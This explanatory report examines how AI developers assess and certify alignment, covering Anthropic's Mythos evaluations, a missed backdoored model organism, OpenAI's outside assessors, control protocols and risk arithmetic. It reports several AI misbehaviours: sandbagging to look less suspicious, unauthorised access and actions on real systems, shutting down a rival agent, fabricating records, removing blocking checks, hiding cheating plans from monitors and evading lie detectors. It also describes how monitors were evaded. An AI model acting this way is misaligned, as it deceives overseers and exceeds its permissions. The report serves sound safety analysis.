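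### Mythos Preview and the flaw that the audit missed

Anthropic said Mythos Preview was its best-aligned model so far but probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any of its models. It compared the model to an experienced mountaineering guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients to more dangerous places.

The claim that a model couldn't hide its goals was also getting weaker. Mythos Preview sometimes completed a suspicious side task undetected while writing out long reasoning, which no earlier model had done. In one test of research ability, it had several submissions with unfairly high scores and chose a lower-scoring one to look less suspicious. Anthropic also discovered that a technical error had let the model's private reasoning affect the reward in 8% of training episodes. This could teach a model to keep incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning.

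But the model was still poor at keeping secrets. When Anthropic gave recent models a password to protect, none could reliably keep it from an AI investigator over a long conversation.

Anthropic considered three explanations for why its assessment of Mythos Preview had found no sign of a hidden goal: the model had no further dangerous tendencies, it had some and hid them, or it had some that the assessment didn't bring out. Anthropic was moderately confident that the model hadn't hidden any, because it seemed to lack the necessary skill, but couldn't rule out that the assessment had failed to bring some out.

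In its latest exercise with a model organism, Anthropic trained a model to put bugs into code only after using the same memory file across several separate sessions. The alignment audit missed this behaviour, even though Anthropic hadn't trained the model to hide it. The separate system that monitors models in use did detect the harmful behaviour, and the tools that monitor training flagged the data.

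Anthropic thought the miss was consistent with its verdict on Mythos Preview. It reasoned that even if the model had a flaw of this kind, the flaw would do no harm until staff began using the model in a way that triggered it. This is reasonable, but it means a new software tool could invalidate the verdict without any change to the model. It isn't clear that reading activations would have helped, since Anthropic had already said its interpretability work was unlikely to catch misalignment that was inactive in the contexts it studied.

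This miss also affects how much confidence Anthropic's earlier exercises should inspire. Across all of them, its methods caught 15 of 19 planted problems:

| Exercise | Caught |
|---|---|
| Model with a hidden objective, examined by people | 1 of 1 |
| Models instructed to show odd behaviours, examined by an AI agent | 7 of 10 |
| Models that became misaligned in realistic training | 4 of 4 |
| Overt saboteurs | 3 of 3 |
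| Model that misbehaved after repeated use of a memory file | 0 of 1 |

These exercises were not independent tests of one method, because Anthropic changed its methods between them. If they had been, the 95% upper bound on the method's miss rate would be about 42%. Anthropic considers its current methods better, but most of the models were easier targets than a competent deceiver would be. Anthropic put extensive effort into making the flaw hard to discover in only one of the first four exercises.

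The update then considers six routes to serious harm, such as sabotaging safety research or copying the model's weights out of the company. For five of them, Anthropic rated its evidence that Mythos Preview wouldn't attempt them as a moderate safeguard. It rated this evidence as weak for the sixth, in which the model sets up unauthorised copies of itself inside the company.

Much of the remaining case depends on human review, security and automated monitors that read the model's outputs and written reasoning. A METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past some of these monitors, and they detected almost none of the attacks that used the best strategy. This part of the case also depended on the model's limited abilities, since Anthropic thought Mythos Preview was unlikely to find such a strategy without being told about the monitors' weaknesses.

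### From "very low" to "low"

The verdict changed because of events outside the assessments. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. A misconfiguration in a contractor's test environment had let the models reach the internet. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests.

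In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. It had described both alignment problems in earlier system cards.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, gives the new rating of "low rather than very low". Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents. Three weeks later, the *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 kept the rating at "low" and referred readers to the August risk report. Neither the incidents nor the stated reason for the change involved a discovery inside a model. Better interpretability might have shown how strong the two tendencies were, but Anthropic already knew from behaviour that they existed.

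The argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of August has eight main claims. One is that the models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about. Anthropic gives four reasons:

- Experience with earlier models makes it unlikely.
- Experience with training processes designed to produce misalignment makes it somewhat unlikely.
- The training of these particular models makes it somewhat unlikely.
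- The alignment assessment makes it unlikely.

Evidence from the model's internals contributes mainly to the last of these four reasons. The reasons can support "very unlikely" only if they don't all fail in the same way. Experience with earlier models isn't fully independent of the alignment assessment, because Anthropic's confidence in those models came partly from similar assessments, so a method of hiding misalignment that went undetected in one assessment might have gone undetected in the others.

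Test awareness remains an unsolved limitation, even after experiments with suppressing it in at least three models. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic thinks models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, and that its ways of measuring this are imperfect. Models may also understand the monitoring better than Anthropic thinks.

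*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. METR didn't examine the models for this review, which it calls relatively lightweight. It could judge whether the report's conclusions followed from the evidence, but not whether the measurements were right. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it redacted nothing, and METR didn't change its conclusions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi says METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low.

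Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to Exame's *Do fim do mundo ao próximo Claude* (2026). In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment is still low, but complains about how Anthropic reaches its risk ratings in general: "A bunch of data is gathered, and then we vibe." The complaint has some force because Anthropic gives its ratings in words such as "low" rather than as probabilities, so outsiders can't calculate how much any piece of evidence, including evidence from the models' internals, changed a rating.

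### A goal for interpretability, set and retired

In February 2026, Anthropic set a public goal of running systematic alignment assessments by 1 October, using both interpretability and other techniques. It aimed to use interpretability to get "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". It also planned to test its alignment arguments thoroughly, probably by running its assessments on model organisms. *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of Anthropic's safety roadmap, gives the original wording.

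Anthropic had high confidence in the other parts of the goal but only moderate confidence in the interpretability parts. One worry was that examining the internals of a new frontier model might take longer than the time available before its release.

On 19 October, Anthropic reported on the results and retired the goal in its current form. Interpretability had become an important part of its assessments, and all recent system cards included evidence from it. The company had tested its arguments on model organisms, though less extensively than intended. It had also checked a sample of its training data against Claude's constitution, which sets out the character and principles Anthropic wants Claude to have. The check found nothing that existing reviews weren't already catching, so the company stopped running it routinely.

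Anthropic's update doesn't address whether including interpretability in every system card revealed anything that behavioural tests would have missed. The suppression result for Mythos Preview is a good candidate, because it suggested that ordinary tests slightly understated the model's willingness to cooperate with misuse. But that finding didn't affect the verdict on autonomous harm.

Another goal on the same roadmap was much easier to check. Anthropic had promised to build an automated system at least as good at finding jailbreaks as the people who report them for rewards through its bug bounty programme. It compared the two on 8 questions and 3 generations of safety filter. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other.

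Anthropic's interpretability goal did not include a comparison that would show whether it had been met. Anthropic could have run its assessment on a set of model organisms built from Claude, with and without access to their internals, and counted the flaws caught each way. AuditBench made this comparison for an open model and found that internal tools helped with some organisms and slightly hurt with others.

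Anthropic (2026) had not replaced the goal as of the 19 October version of its roadmap. It said it was still considering which goals would be most effective for alignment and would publish more later. It promised to keep the public constitution up to date in the meantime. It also set a deadline of 15 December for a proposal on how governments could support outside evaluators who work inside AI companies.

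### How OpenAI measures alignment

OpenAI describes three approaches to measuring alignment, all of which depend on what models do and write.

The first is a fixed set of tests for known problems. The problems OpenAI tests for in its GPT-6.2 models include agents getting around an explicit refusal of permission, hiding that they couldn't finish a task, exposing sensitive data and following unauthorised requests from other agents. OpenAI can repeat the tests on each new model to see whether a problem has got better or worse.

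The second approach is to observe models during training and real use. OpenAI tracks signs of misalignment throughout reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. It uses these signs to help decide whether to continue, change or pause training. It also monitors models as they work for its own researchers. These observations cover real tasks, but a rare failure may take a long time to appear. Safeguards that block harmful actions also make it harder to learn what the model would have done without them.

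OpenAI partly avoids this problem by taking real conversations, removing identifying details, and having different models continue from the same point. When the original task involved software tools, another model simulates the tools' responses. This makes comparisons fairer, but a mistake in a simulated response can reveal that the situation is artificial.

The third approach uses AI agents to search for misbehaviour. They vary the task and adjust each attempt based on how the model responded to the last. These agents have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked them, and making up records to replace lost data without telling the user. OpenAI hopes to make such auditing a core source of evidence for its safety cases.

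Anthropic uses similar methods, but the two companies deal with test awareness differently. Anthropic can suppress the model's internal signs of recognising a test and see what changes. OpenAI tries to make tests more realistic and checks whether they predict behaviour in real use. OpenAI's approach has the advantage of not depending on anyone interpreting activations correctly. But it needs constant work, because a test that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be obviously artificial to the next. It also can't easily check situations that are too rare or too dangerous to observe in real use, which would worry a certifier most.

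### OpenAI's outside assessors

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match a pledge by Anthropic to give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. The blog thezvi quotes the main terms:

| Assessor | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it |
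| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests |
| Goodfire | The internals of models, mainly to monitor and debug training |

Apollo will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It will assess four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive for subversion, meaning covert action against their developers.
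- Strong tests and deliberate attempts to provoke subversion do not produce it.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

This resembles Anthropic's argument about Opus 4.6. If Apollo finds no subversion in tests or internal use, that will be reassuring only to the extent that the fourth claim is true. The claim is most plausible for complicated plans, because a model probably has to write down some of its reasoning to carry them out. It is less plausible for simple sabotage. Anthropic noted in its April update that a model could do slightly worse than its best on safety research without writing any reasoning about it. An assessor might have to look inside the model to detect that.

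The agreements also limit what the public will learn. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence behind its conclusions, though not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. METR's assessment is narrower than the one it proposed.

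thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of Altman's promise. The projects are short, and assessors have no access to the company's Slack messages and can speak to only some of its staff. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired made similar criticisms, and said that the arrangement would make it easy for the company to hide things.

Goodfire's project is the one that focuses on model internals. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make models safer, though Goodfire will also publish some of them. This may well be the best use of interpretability at present, but it could make the same methods less useful for certification. If OpenAI keeps adjusting its training until Goodfire's tools stop finding problems, it may fix the problems, or it may end up with a model whose problems those tools can't detect. Grosse's sketch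 was meant to avoid this by keeping the features used in the assessment out of training. Adjusting the training by hand puts much less pressure on a model than rewarding it directly for having clean internals, but a certifier would still want to examine the finished model with some methods that OpenAI hadn't used while developing it.

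## How sure a decision needs to be, and how long a verdict lasts

Outsiders can't tell from a rating such as "low" whether the same evidence would be good enough for another decision. An invented example shows which numbers they would need to judge this.

Suppose that, before an assessment, a certifier thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is misaligned. The assessment clears 95% of aligned models and has a miss rate of m. After a pass, the chance that the model is misaligned is

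(0.10 × m) / (0.10 × m + 0.90 × 0.95).

Among 1,000 such models, 100 would be misaligned and 900 aligned. With a miss rate of 20%, 20 of the misaligned models would pass, along with 855 of the aligned ones. So 20 of the 875 models that pass, or about 2.3%, would be misaligned.

| Miss rate | Chance that a cleared model is misaligned | Planted flaws caught in a row to support that miss rate |
|---|---|---|
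| 63% | 6.9% | 3 |
| 20% | 2.3% | 14 |
| 5% | 0.6% | 59 |
| 0.86% | 0.1% | about 350 |

The last column uses the same 95% bound and assumptions as for auditing games. The three model organisms in Grosse's sketch could support only the first row. A pass would lower the certifier's estimate from 10% to 6.9%, which would hardly justify a certificate.

A fail isn't conclusive either. At a miss rate of 20%, the assessment rejects 80 misaligned models and 45 aligned ones, so more than a third of the rejected models are aligned. A developer whose model fails therefore has a good reason to adjust it and try again. But if a misaligned model has an independent 20% chance of passing on each attempt, 67% of misaligned models will pass within five attempts, and a model that passes will have about a 7% chance of being misaligned. A certificate would therefore have to state how many attempts the developer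 had made.

### The same verdict for different jobs

Whether 2.3% is low enough depends on what the model will do. Suppose it will summarise documents for people who read every summary, and a misaligned model in that job would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing serious harm, so the overall risk is about 1 in 44,000. If the model will instead do research inside an AI company, with access to the code that trains its successors, the chance of serious harm from a misaligned model might be 1 in 5, which makes the overall risk about 1 in 220.

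To make the second job as safe as the first by better examination alone, the developer would need to show a miss rate of about 0.1%, which would require catching roughly 3,000 planted flaws without a miss. Restricting what the model can reach would probably be much easier.

A regulator also has to think about more than one model. If it cleared 30 models, each with an independent 2.3% chance of being misaligned, there would be an even chance that at least one was misaligned.

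### Where the 10% would come from

The 10% in the example is invented, and a real certifier would have to defend some figure. In the February risk report, Anthropic lists three sources for its "prior expectations": experience with earlier models, the incentives in training, and the difficulty of producing coherently or subtly misaligned models even for research.

Experience with earlier models is the easiest evidence to quantify, but it provides only weak assurance. If a developer had released 20 models and found none to be misaligned, the 95% upper bound on the rate of misalignment would still be about 14%, assuming somebody would have noticed any misalignment. The record of weaker models may also be a poor guide to a much stronger one. In August, Anthropic listed as a limitation of its argument that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale.

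Studying the incentives in training can show that nothing obviously rewards a dangerous goal, but not how often such goals appear anyway. If researchers struggle to make a subtly misaligned model on purpose, that is some evidence that one is unlikely to arise by accident. But they work with far less computing power than a frontier training run uses, and they may lack the skill to make one.

Two people could agree about every experiment and still disagree a hundredfold about how much more evidence they need, because they chose different starting probabilities. To get from 1% down to 0.1%, a certifier needs a miss rate of about 9%, which takes 31 planted flaws. To get there from 50%, the certifier needs a miss rate just under 0.1%, which takes about 3,150 flaws.

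### Combining two kinds of evidence

Instead of perfecting one assessment, a certifier could use two. Suppose that each has a miss rate of 20% and clears 95% of aligned models, and that a model passes both. If the two fail independently, only 4% of misaligned models get through, and the chance that this model is misaligned falls to about 0.5%. If they always give the same verdict, the second pass adds nothing and the figure stays at 2.3%. In general,

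combined miss rate = first miss rate × share of those misses that the second assessment also misses.

If that share is 50%, the combined miss rate is 10% and the probability after two passes is about 1.2%.

The certifier therefore needs the second assessment's miss rate on the misaligned models that the first one missed, not on misaligned models in general. To estimate that rate, somebody has to collect those models and run the second assessment on them alone.

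The best argument for examining a model's internals, even with mediocre tools, is that doing so might reveal what checks on its output miss. If a model recognises that it is being tested, a behavioural test and a monitor that reads its written reasoning might both miss a flaw, because both depend on what the model writes. A probe of its internals might still detect that recognition. But if researchers have validated the probe and the output checks on the same few model organisms, all of them could miss a flaw unlike any in those organisms.

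### Why one in a billion doesn't carry over

Aviation has numerical targets much stricter than any of these. American and European regulators accept a failure that would destroy a large passenger aircraft only if it is extremely improbable, which conventionally means a chance of about one in a billion per hour of flight. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one in 10,000 per year for serious damage to a reactor's core.

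Engineers calculate the aviation figure from the aircraft's parts because establishing it through test flights would take too long. For 95% confidence, one aircraft would have to fly for 3 billion hours, or more than 340,000 years, without such a failure. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. Much of the engineers' work is checking that no single cause, such as a fire, could disable both.

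An AI developer can't do the same calculation because a model has no parts with known failure rates. Unlike an aircraft part, a model might also behave better while it's being inspected. And every copy of a model has the same weights, so misalignment could make millions of sessions go wrong for the same reason on the same day.

Even in aviation, regulators don't usually assign a probability to a mistake in software. They require stricter development and checking when a mistake would have worse consequences, and Feakins, Habli and Morgan want something similar for AI. AI developers could at least do as aviation does and decide, before testing a system, what standard it has to meet.

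### What Anthropic's policy requires

Anthropic has no numerical target for misalignment. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, instead describes the kind of argument a developer should be able to make. The role of interpretability in that argument has changed.

When the company announced the first version in 2023, it said its future ASL-4 measures might require methods that were still unsolved research problems, such as using interpretability to demonstrate mechanistically that a model was unlikely to engage in certain catastrophic behaviours.

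Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required an "affirmative case" once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. The case had to identify the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels, with evidence on alignment, capabilities and safeguards. By February 2026, Anthropic thought Opus 4.6 was still below the threshold, but said that ruling out that level of capability was getting harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like".

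Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the policy with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which recommends that any frontier developer make a "strong argument" that its systems are safe enough. What the developer should argue depends on what the systems can do. For models that could sabotage a major AI company, it should argue that they won't carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely. For models that could automate the work of top research teams, it should argue that nobody has trained them, deliberately or inadvertently, to have dangerous goals, or that they are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own.

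The first half of that last standard is close to an alignment certificate. The "or" means a developer could meet the standard without one, for example by monitoring the model closely and restricting its access.

These are recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic commits itself to making a strong argument only if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to develop one. In that case it promises to delay development and deployment as needed, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. If all its competitors with such models can make strong arguments, it promises to match their overall level of risk reduction.

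Anthropic says it can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations or safeguards will be needed, and that its earlier lists of required controls were too rigid. That wording is still in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July. The company now includes interpretability in its own plans as something its alignment assessments should "meaningfully" incorporate, but not as a requirement for a strong argument.

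There is a good reason for this vagueness. If Anthropic had written a precise interpretability requirement in 2024, it would probably have been about sparse autoencoders. By late 2026 many researchers were arguing that single neurons work at least as well, so a developer could have been complying with a test that many of them no longer trusted.

The drawback of a vague standard is that it is easy to meet. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi objects that Anthropic decides for itself whether its argument is strong, and that anyone who badly wants to release a model can write a safety case that they themselves find convincing. Anthropic partly agrees. It acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment, and thinks third parties should ideally judge the arguments. But under version 3.0, its chief executive and a designated officer make the final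 decision, and the policy requires outside review only when a report covers highly capable models and leaves out important information. thezvi concedes that a government with the power to judge arguments would have an arbitrary veto, and doesn't know of a process that everyone could trust.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similarly open-ended promise when the company's shares began trading in November 2026. He said the company would take "as long as is necessary to have confidence" that its systems are safe and will stay under human control (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, 2026). Anthropic now has shareholders who want profits. Unless it states how much confidence it needs, they and everyone else will find it hard to tell whether it waited long enough.

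### What the law requires

The main laws on frontier models don't supply the missing standard. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, but it doesn't require them to examine internals. The Act's voluntary code of practice comes closer, because companies that sign it agree to give evaluation teams adequate access to their models, which can include activations. But the evaluators don't have to reach any particular finding about those activations. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, but lets them choose the methods.

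Amodei has proposed a stricter law. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, companies would have to assess alignment risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would run compulsory tests. Regulators could block training, internal use or release if they judged the risk unacceptable, so someone would have to decide what "unacceptable" means for alignment.

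*Interpretability as Alignment* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) argues that certifiers should rely on evidence about the internal causes of a model's behaviour. A certifier might repeat a standard set of interventions on each new version of a model to check that an important circuit still works in the same way. This is a position paper and doesn't test the idea on a frontier model. It also warns of "explanation theater", in which a compelling story about a model fails under scrutiny. A law that demanded internal evidence before anyone could grade it well would probably produce many such explanations.

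### What would void a verdict

If a certifier did get the probability down to 0.1%, that figure would apply only to one set of weights, used with the kinds of contexts and tools the certifier had examined.

Companies have mostly decided when to reassess based on elapsed time and changes in capability. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic repeated its full capability tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. In version 3.0, it promises a risk report every three to six months, with an update in between if it releases a significantly more capable model. thezvi points out that three to six months is a long time when new models come out about every two months.

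Alignment can change without a noticeable change in capability. The narrow fine-tuning behind emergent misalignment takes a tiny fraction of the computing power that would have triggered a reassessment. So a certificate would have to identify the exact weights and lapse when they changed. After a small update, the developer might only need to confirm that its probes and features still work on the new weights, but it would need evidence that this quick check catches the changes that matter.

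A model's behavior can also change while its weights stay the same. Grosse worried that a model's representations might drift over a long session, and Anthropic's audit missed a model organism that misbehaved only after using the same memory file several times. A certifier who has examined sessions of up to an hour has learned little about an agent that runs for a month and keeps notes.

New tools and permissions matter for the same reason, as does the presence of other agents. ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* describes an experiment from Anthropic's August risk report in which several Claude agents shared a workspace and competed for resources. Mythos 5 forcibly shut down a rival agent. An assessment of the model working alone would not have covered that situation.

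These conditions can change without anyone deciding to change them. *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), a Russian news report, reports that an internal setting switched off Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons on the platforms where contractors rate its models. The setting also switched off logging, and both stayed off for 11 months and 133 million conversations. The company's February risk report hadn't considered those platforms as a source of risk. This was a failure of protection against misuse, not of alignment, but an alignment verdict that relies on monitoring could also be wrong from the first day if the monitoring is already off.

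### Training against the measurements

A verdict also loses its basis if the developer has trained the model on the measurements behind it, which is why Grosse's sketch kept the alarm's features out of training. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 argues in a separate section that there was little significant risk of this, and Anthropic considered the risk again for Mythos Preview.

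In a 2025 experiment, OpenAI researchers penalised a model whenever a monitor found plans to cheat in its written reasoning. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped writing down the plans. Activations are different from written reasoning, but a model penalised for signs of cheating in its activations might learn to hide those signs too.

Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave, of the research group FAR.AI, ran a closer test in the same year. A lie detector based on a model's activations determined which answers got careful grading, so the model could be rewarded for a lie only if the detector missed it. With one common training method, some models learned to evade the detector and deceived in more than 85% of cases. But when the detector caught a large enough share of lies, or when training kept the model close enough to its starting point, the model became honest instead.

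The second result gives some support to people who want to use interpretability in training. They argue more broadly that finding a flaw in a finished model doesn't fix it, and that a developer who can see a bad trait forming should do something about it. They also have methods that are less likely to teach the model to hide the trait. In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested one that doesn't reward a model for fooling a detector. They steered models towards an undesirable trait during fine-tuning, which reduced how far training shifted the weights towards it. When they removed the steering, the models showed less of the trait than they otherwise would have.

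Goodfire went further in 2026 and used probes that detect made-up claims as a source of reward for training the open model Gemma 3 12B. When run alongside the probes, the trained model was 58% less likely to make things up than the original. The probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, so the model in training couldn't raise its reward just by changing its own activations. It could still learn to write false statements that the frozen copy would treat as plausible.

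Sengupta and colleagues would build interpretability in even earlier, by designing networks whose parts are easier to separate and inspect. They accept that these constraints may make the networks somewhat less capable.

Using these tools to build models seems well justified, especially with methods that don't reward the model for passing. But the developer then needs other probes for the certificate, and these help only if they would catch a model that had learned to evade the ones used to build it. If all the probes read nearly the same direction in the activations, the developer has no independent check. A certifier would need a record of every measurement that influenced training, including those that staff used informally to choose between versions of the model.

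### When AI systems do the analysis

AI agents already search transcripts, label features and run much of the auditing, because there is too much for people to read. Relying on them adds another way for the evidence to fail.

The failure may be a simple mistake. After its models had broken into real systems during tests, Anthropic used an agent-run search of about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The search found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts. Staff found those in August while collecting material for METR, with a fourth incident among them. In the case of the disabled filters, the company had Claude Sonnet 5 review the affected conversations. It flagged 1,197, and 62 were read closely. The conclusion that there was no clear malicious use depends almost entirely on Sonnet 5 having flagged the right conversations.

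A worse possibility is that the AI auditor has the same flaw as the model it examines and deliberately passes it. Suppose an auditor catches 95% of misaligned models when it tries to, but passes the one in ten that share its own misalignment. The overall miss rate is then 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05, or 14.5%, and the chance that a cleared model is misaligned is 1.7% instead of 0.6%. Tests with planted flaws might not reveal this, because the auditor could report those flaws honestly.

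Anthropic recognises in its policy that AI systems able to automate the work of top research teams might do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment while also being good at manipulating evidence. Once AI systems reach that point, the policy recommends "very high evidentiary standards" and careful analysis of whether they have tampered with key evidence. One of its criteria for that point is a doubling of the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due to automation. The Los Angeles Times reports a METR finding that Anthropic is developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. The policy uses a different baseline, so this finding doesn't establish that Anthropic has crossed the threshold, but it suggests the stricter standard may be needed soon.

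A developer could use an auditor from another company, or an older model that it has more reason to trust, though the older model would be a less capable auditor. The developer could also put known problems into the auditor's ordinary work, with no sign that they are tests, and count how many it reports.

AI reviewers can still be useful when their own alignment is in doubt. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 access to internal documents and asked it to judge how honest the August risk report was. According to the same Russian report, the model called the risk report mostly candid but raised three objections: one section was more reassuring than the full record justified, a mechanism for excluding data had failed repeatedly, and the most informative incident had been left out. Anthropic called the criticism fair and published it. People with access to the record can check each of those objections, but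 they would have to redo the review to check whether the risk report was mostly candid.

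## Why researchers cannot yet name the endpoint, and whether one is needed

Several of the people best placed to write a standard for certifying alignment have said they don't know how. In 2023 Hubinger thought it "very unclear" what proof of understanding would look like. A year later, in Anthropic's safety case sketches, Grosse wrote that showing directly that a model isn't malign would be preferable, but that he was "not aware of a promising strategy" for doing so in general. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei opposed, for now, a legal duty to examine models' internals because it wasn't clear what the law should require companies to do.

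In November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* still listed the meaning of mechanistic understanding among the field's open problems. One researcher might explain a circuit in terms of the words the model attends to, another in terms of the underlying matrices, and both explanations might fit every experiment. The survey leaves open whether a network has one correct explanation or several.

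Hubinger has argued for leaving the standard blank for now. He thought any definition written today would be easy to game, because the available measures of understanding are easy to game, and that it would lead people to believe researchers know more than they do. He wanted safety policies to state explicitly that nobody knows what the standard should be. One critic replied that whether tests of understanding exist doesn't affect whether they are necessary. A policy could leave the test unspecified and still forbid the release of any model that hasn't passed one.

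### The argument in four premises

The case that nobody can name an endpoint yet goes roughly as follows. To name one, researchers would need:

1. a definition of alignment in terms of a model's internals
2. a measure of how much of the safety-relevant computation an examination has covered
3. ground truth, meaning models whose real alignment is known, to check verdicts against
4. an agreed tolerance for error

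They have settled none of these, so they can't name an endpoint.

People dispute every premise. Researchers who work on AI control, which aims to limit the harm that even a misaligned model can do, deny that a developer needs the definition. Cammarata would dispute the claim about coverage because he thinks a network's neurons already form a readable and complete list. *Understanding AI from the Inside* argues, more pessimistically, that any explanation simple enough for people to read discards information, and that researchers could not estimate how much without understanding the computation they were trying to simplify.

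Hubinger points to model organisms as a source of ground truth. He values them for testing because researchers know which flaws they planted. Such tests are useful to the extent that planted flaws resemble natural ones.

The tolerances people have proposed are far apart and measure different things. Neel Nanda has suggested that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. A commenter on one of Anthropic's plans suggested that reasonable assurance would mean a total risk of takeover, escape or severe sabotage below 0.5% over the whole period in which models are at about the ASL-4 level. If there is a 10% chance that a model will attempt a catastrophe, safeguards that stop 95% of attempts would reduce the risk to the commenter's 0.5%, but they would let through 50 times as many attempts as safeguards that stop 99.9%.

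The argument is weakest where it assumes that every endpoint needs all four things. A certificate of alignment probably needs all four, but a developer who only wants to know whether to release a model might manage with fewer.

### Doing without a definition of alignment

Grosse's post contains two sketches that don't rely on reading the model's mind. One begins with a simple identity:

P(misaligned and catastrophe) = P(misaligned) × P(catastrophe, given misaligned).

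An alignment certificate is meant to reduce the chance that a model is misaligned, while AI control is meant to reduce the chance that a misaligned model causes a catastrophe. Suppose the first chance is 10% and the second is 20%, for a total risk of 2%. An examination that cut the chance of misalignment to 0.1% would reduce the risk to 0.02%. Safeguards that cut the chance of a misaligned model causing a catastrophe to 0.2% would reduce the risk by the same amount, but the developer would still not know whether its model was aligned.

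In the sketch, the developer uses a weaker, trusted model to sort every response into "safe", "unsure" or "likely malign". The system withholds the unsure responses and sends the likely malign ones to a safety team. To test this, the developer trains the stronger model to attack as well as it can in simulated situations that the model can't tell apart from real ones. The developer can then claim that if the stronger model had more than an X% chance of causing serious harm, it would also have more than a Y% chance of setting off the alarm.

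This avoids defining alignment, but someone still has to choose X and Y and show that the practice attacks were as good as real ones. Anthropic lists other limits. Realistic simulations are very hard to produce in enough variety. The monitoring would not cover a stolen copy of the model. A developer might also have to delay a release because its monitors weren't accurate enough, even with almost no evidence that the model was dangerous, which would be hard to defend to shareholders.

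The commenter who proposed the 0.5% figure hoped that control could cut risk more than tenfold with substantial effort. They gave mechanistic interpretability less than a 10% chance of cutting risk tenfold compared with simpler methods.

In Grosse's other sketch, the developer tries to rule out particular ways a model could become malign. For instance, a model might learn a mixture of characters from its pretraining text, and later training might strengthen the bad ones. The developer would study what each stage of that later training does and argue that none of them strengthens the bad characters. This is easier than showing that a model is not malign in any way. But the argument still has a coverage problem, because it addresses only the mechanisms that somebody has thought of.

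### Asking whether the decision-maker understands enough

Some researchers think a standard can be set before these problems are solved. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose judging whether the person who approves a model understands enough to make that particular decision. They worry about executives approving safety cases under time pressure, especially cases that AI systems helped write and that read well even though no one has understood them.

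Under their method, the decision-maker has to understand the decision, how it is framed, the system in its setting, and the argument that the system is safe. For each of these, the decision-maker has to show they can explain it, reason with it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it. They also have to write down what they don't understand and whether it matters.

A separate document justifies the argument itself. It has to be coherent, rest on evidence, and either agree with outside sources or explain why it doesn't. It also has to list its "felicitous falsehoods", the philosopher Catherine Elgin's term for simplifications that are false but true enough for the purpose. One example is the assumption that a feature stands for exactly one concept. This may be true enough for deciding which transcripts to read, but far too inaccurate to support a claim that no feature in the model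 is involved in deception.

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write its safety-critical code, and on Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's argument that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Working through the checks led them to change the decision and the system as well as the paperwork. They designed tests for decision-makers but haven't yet given them to anyone.

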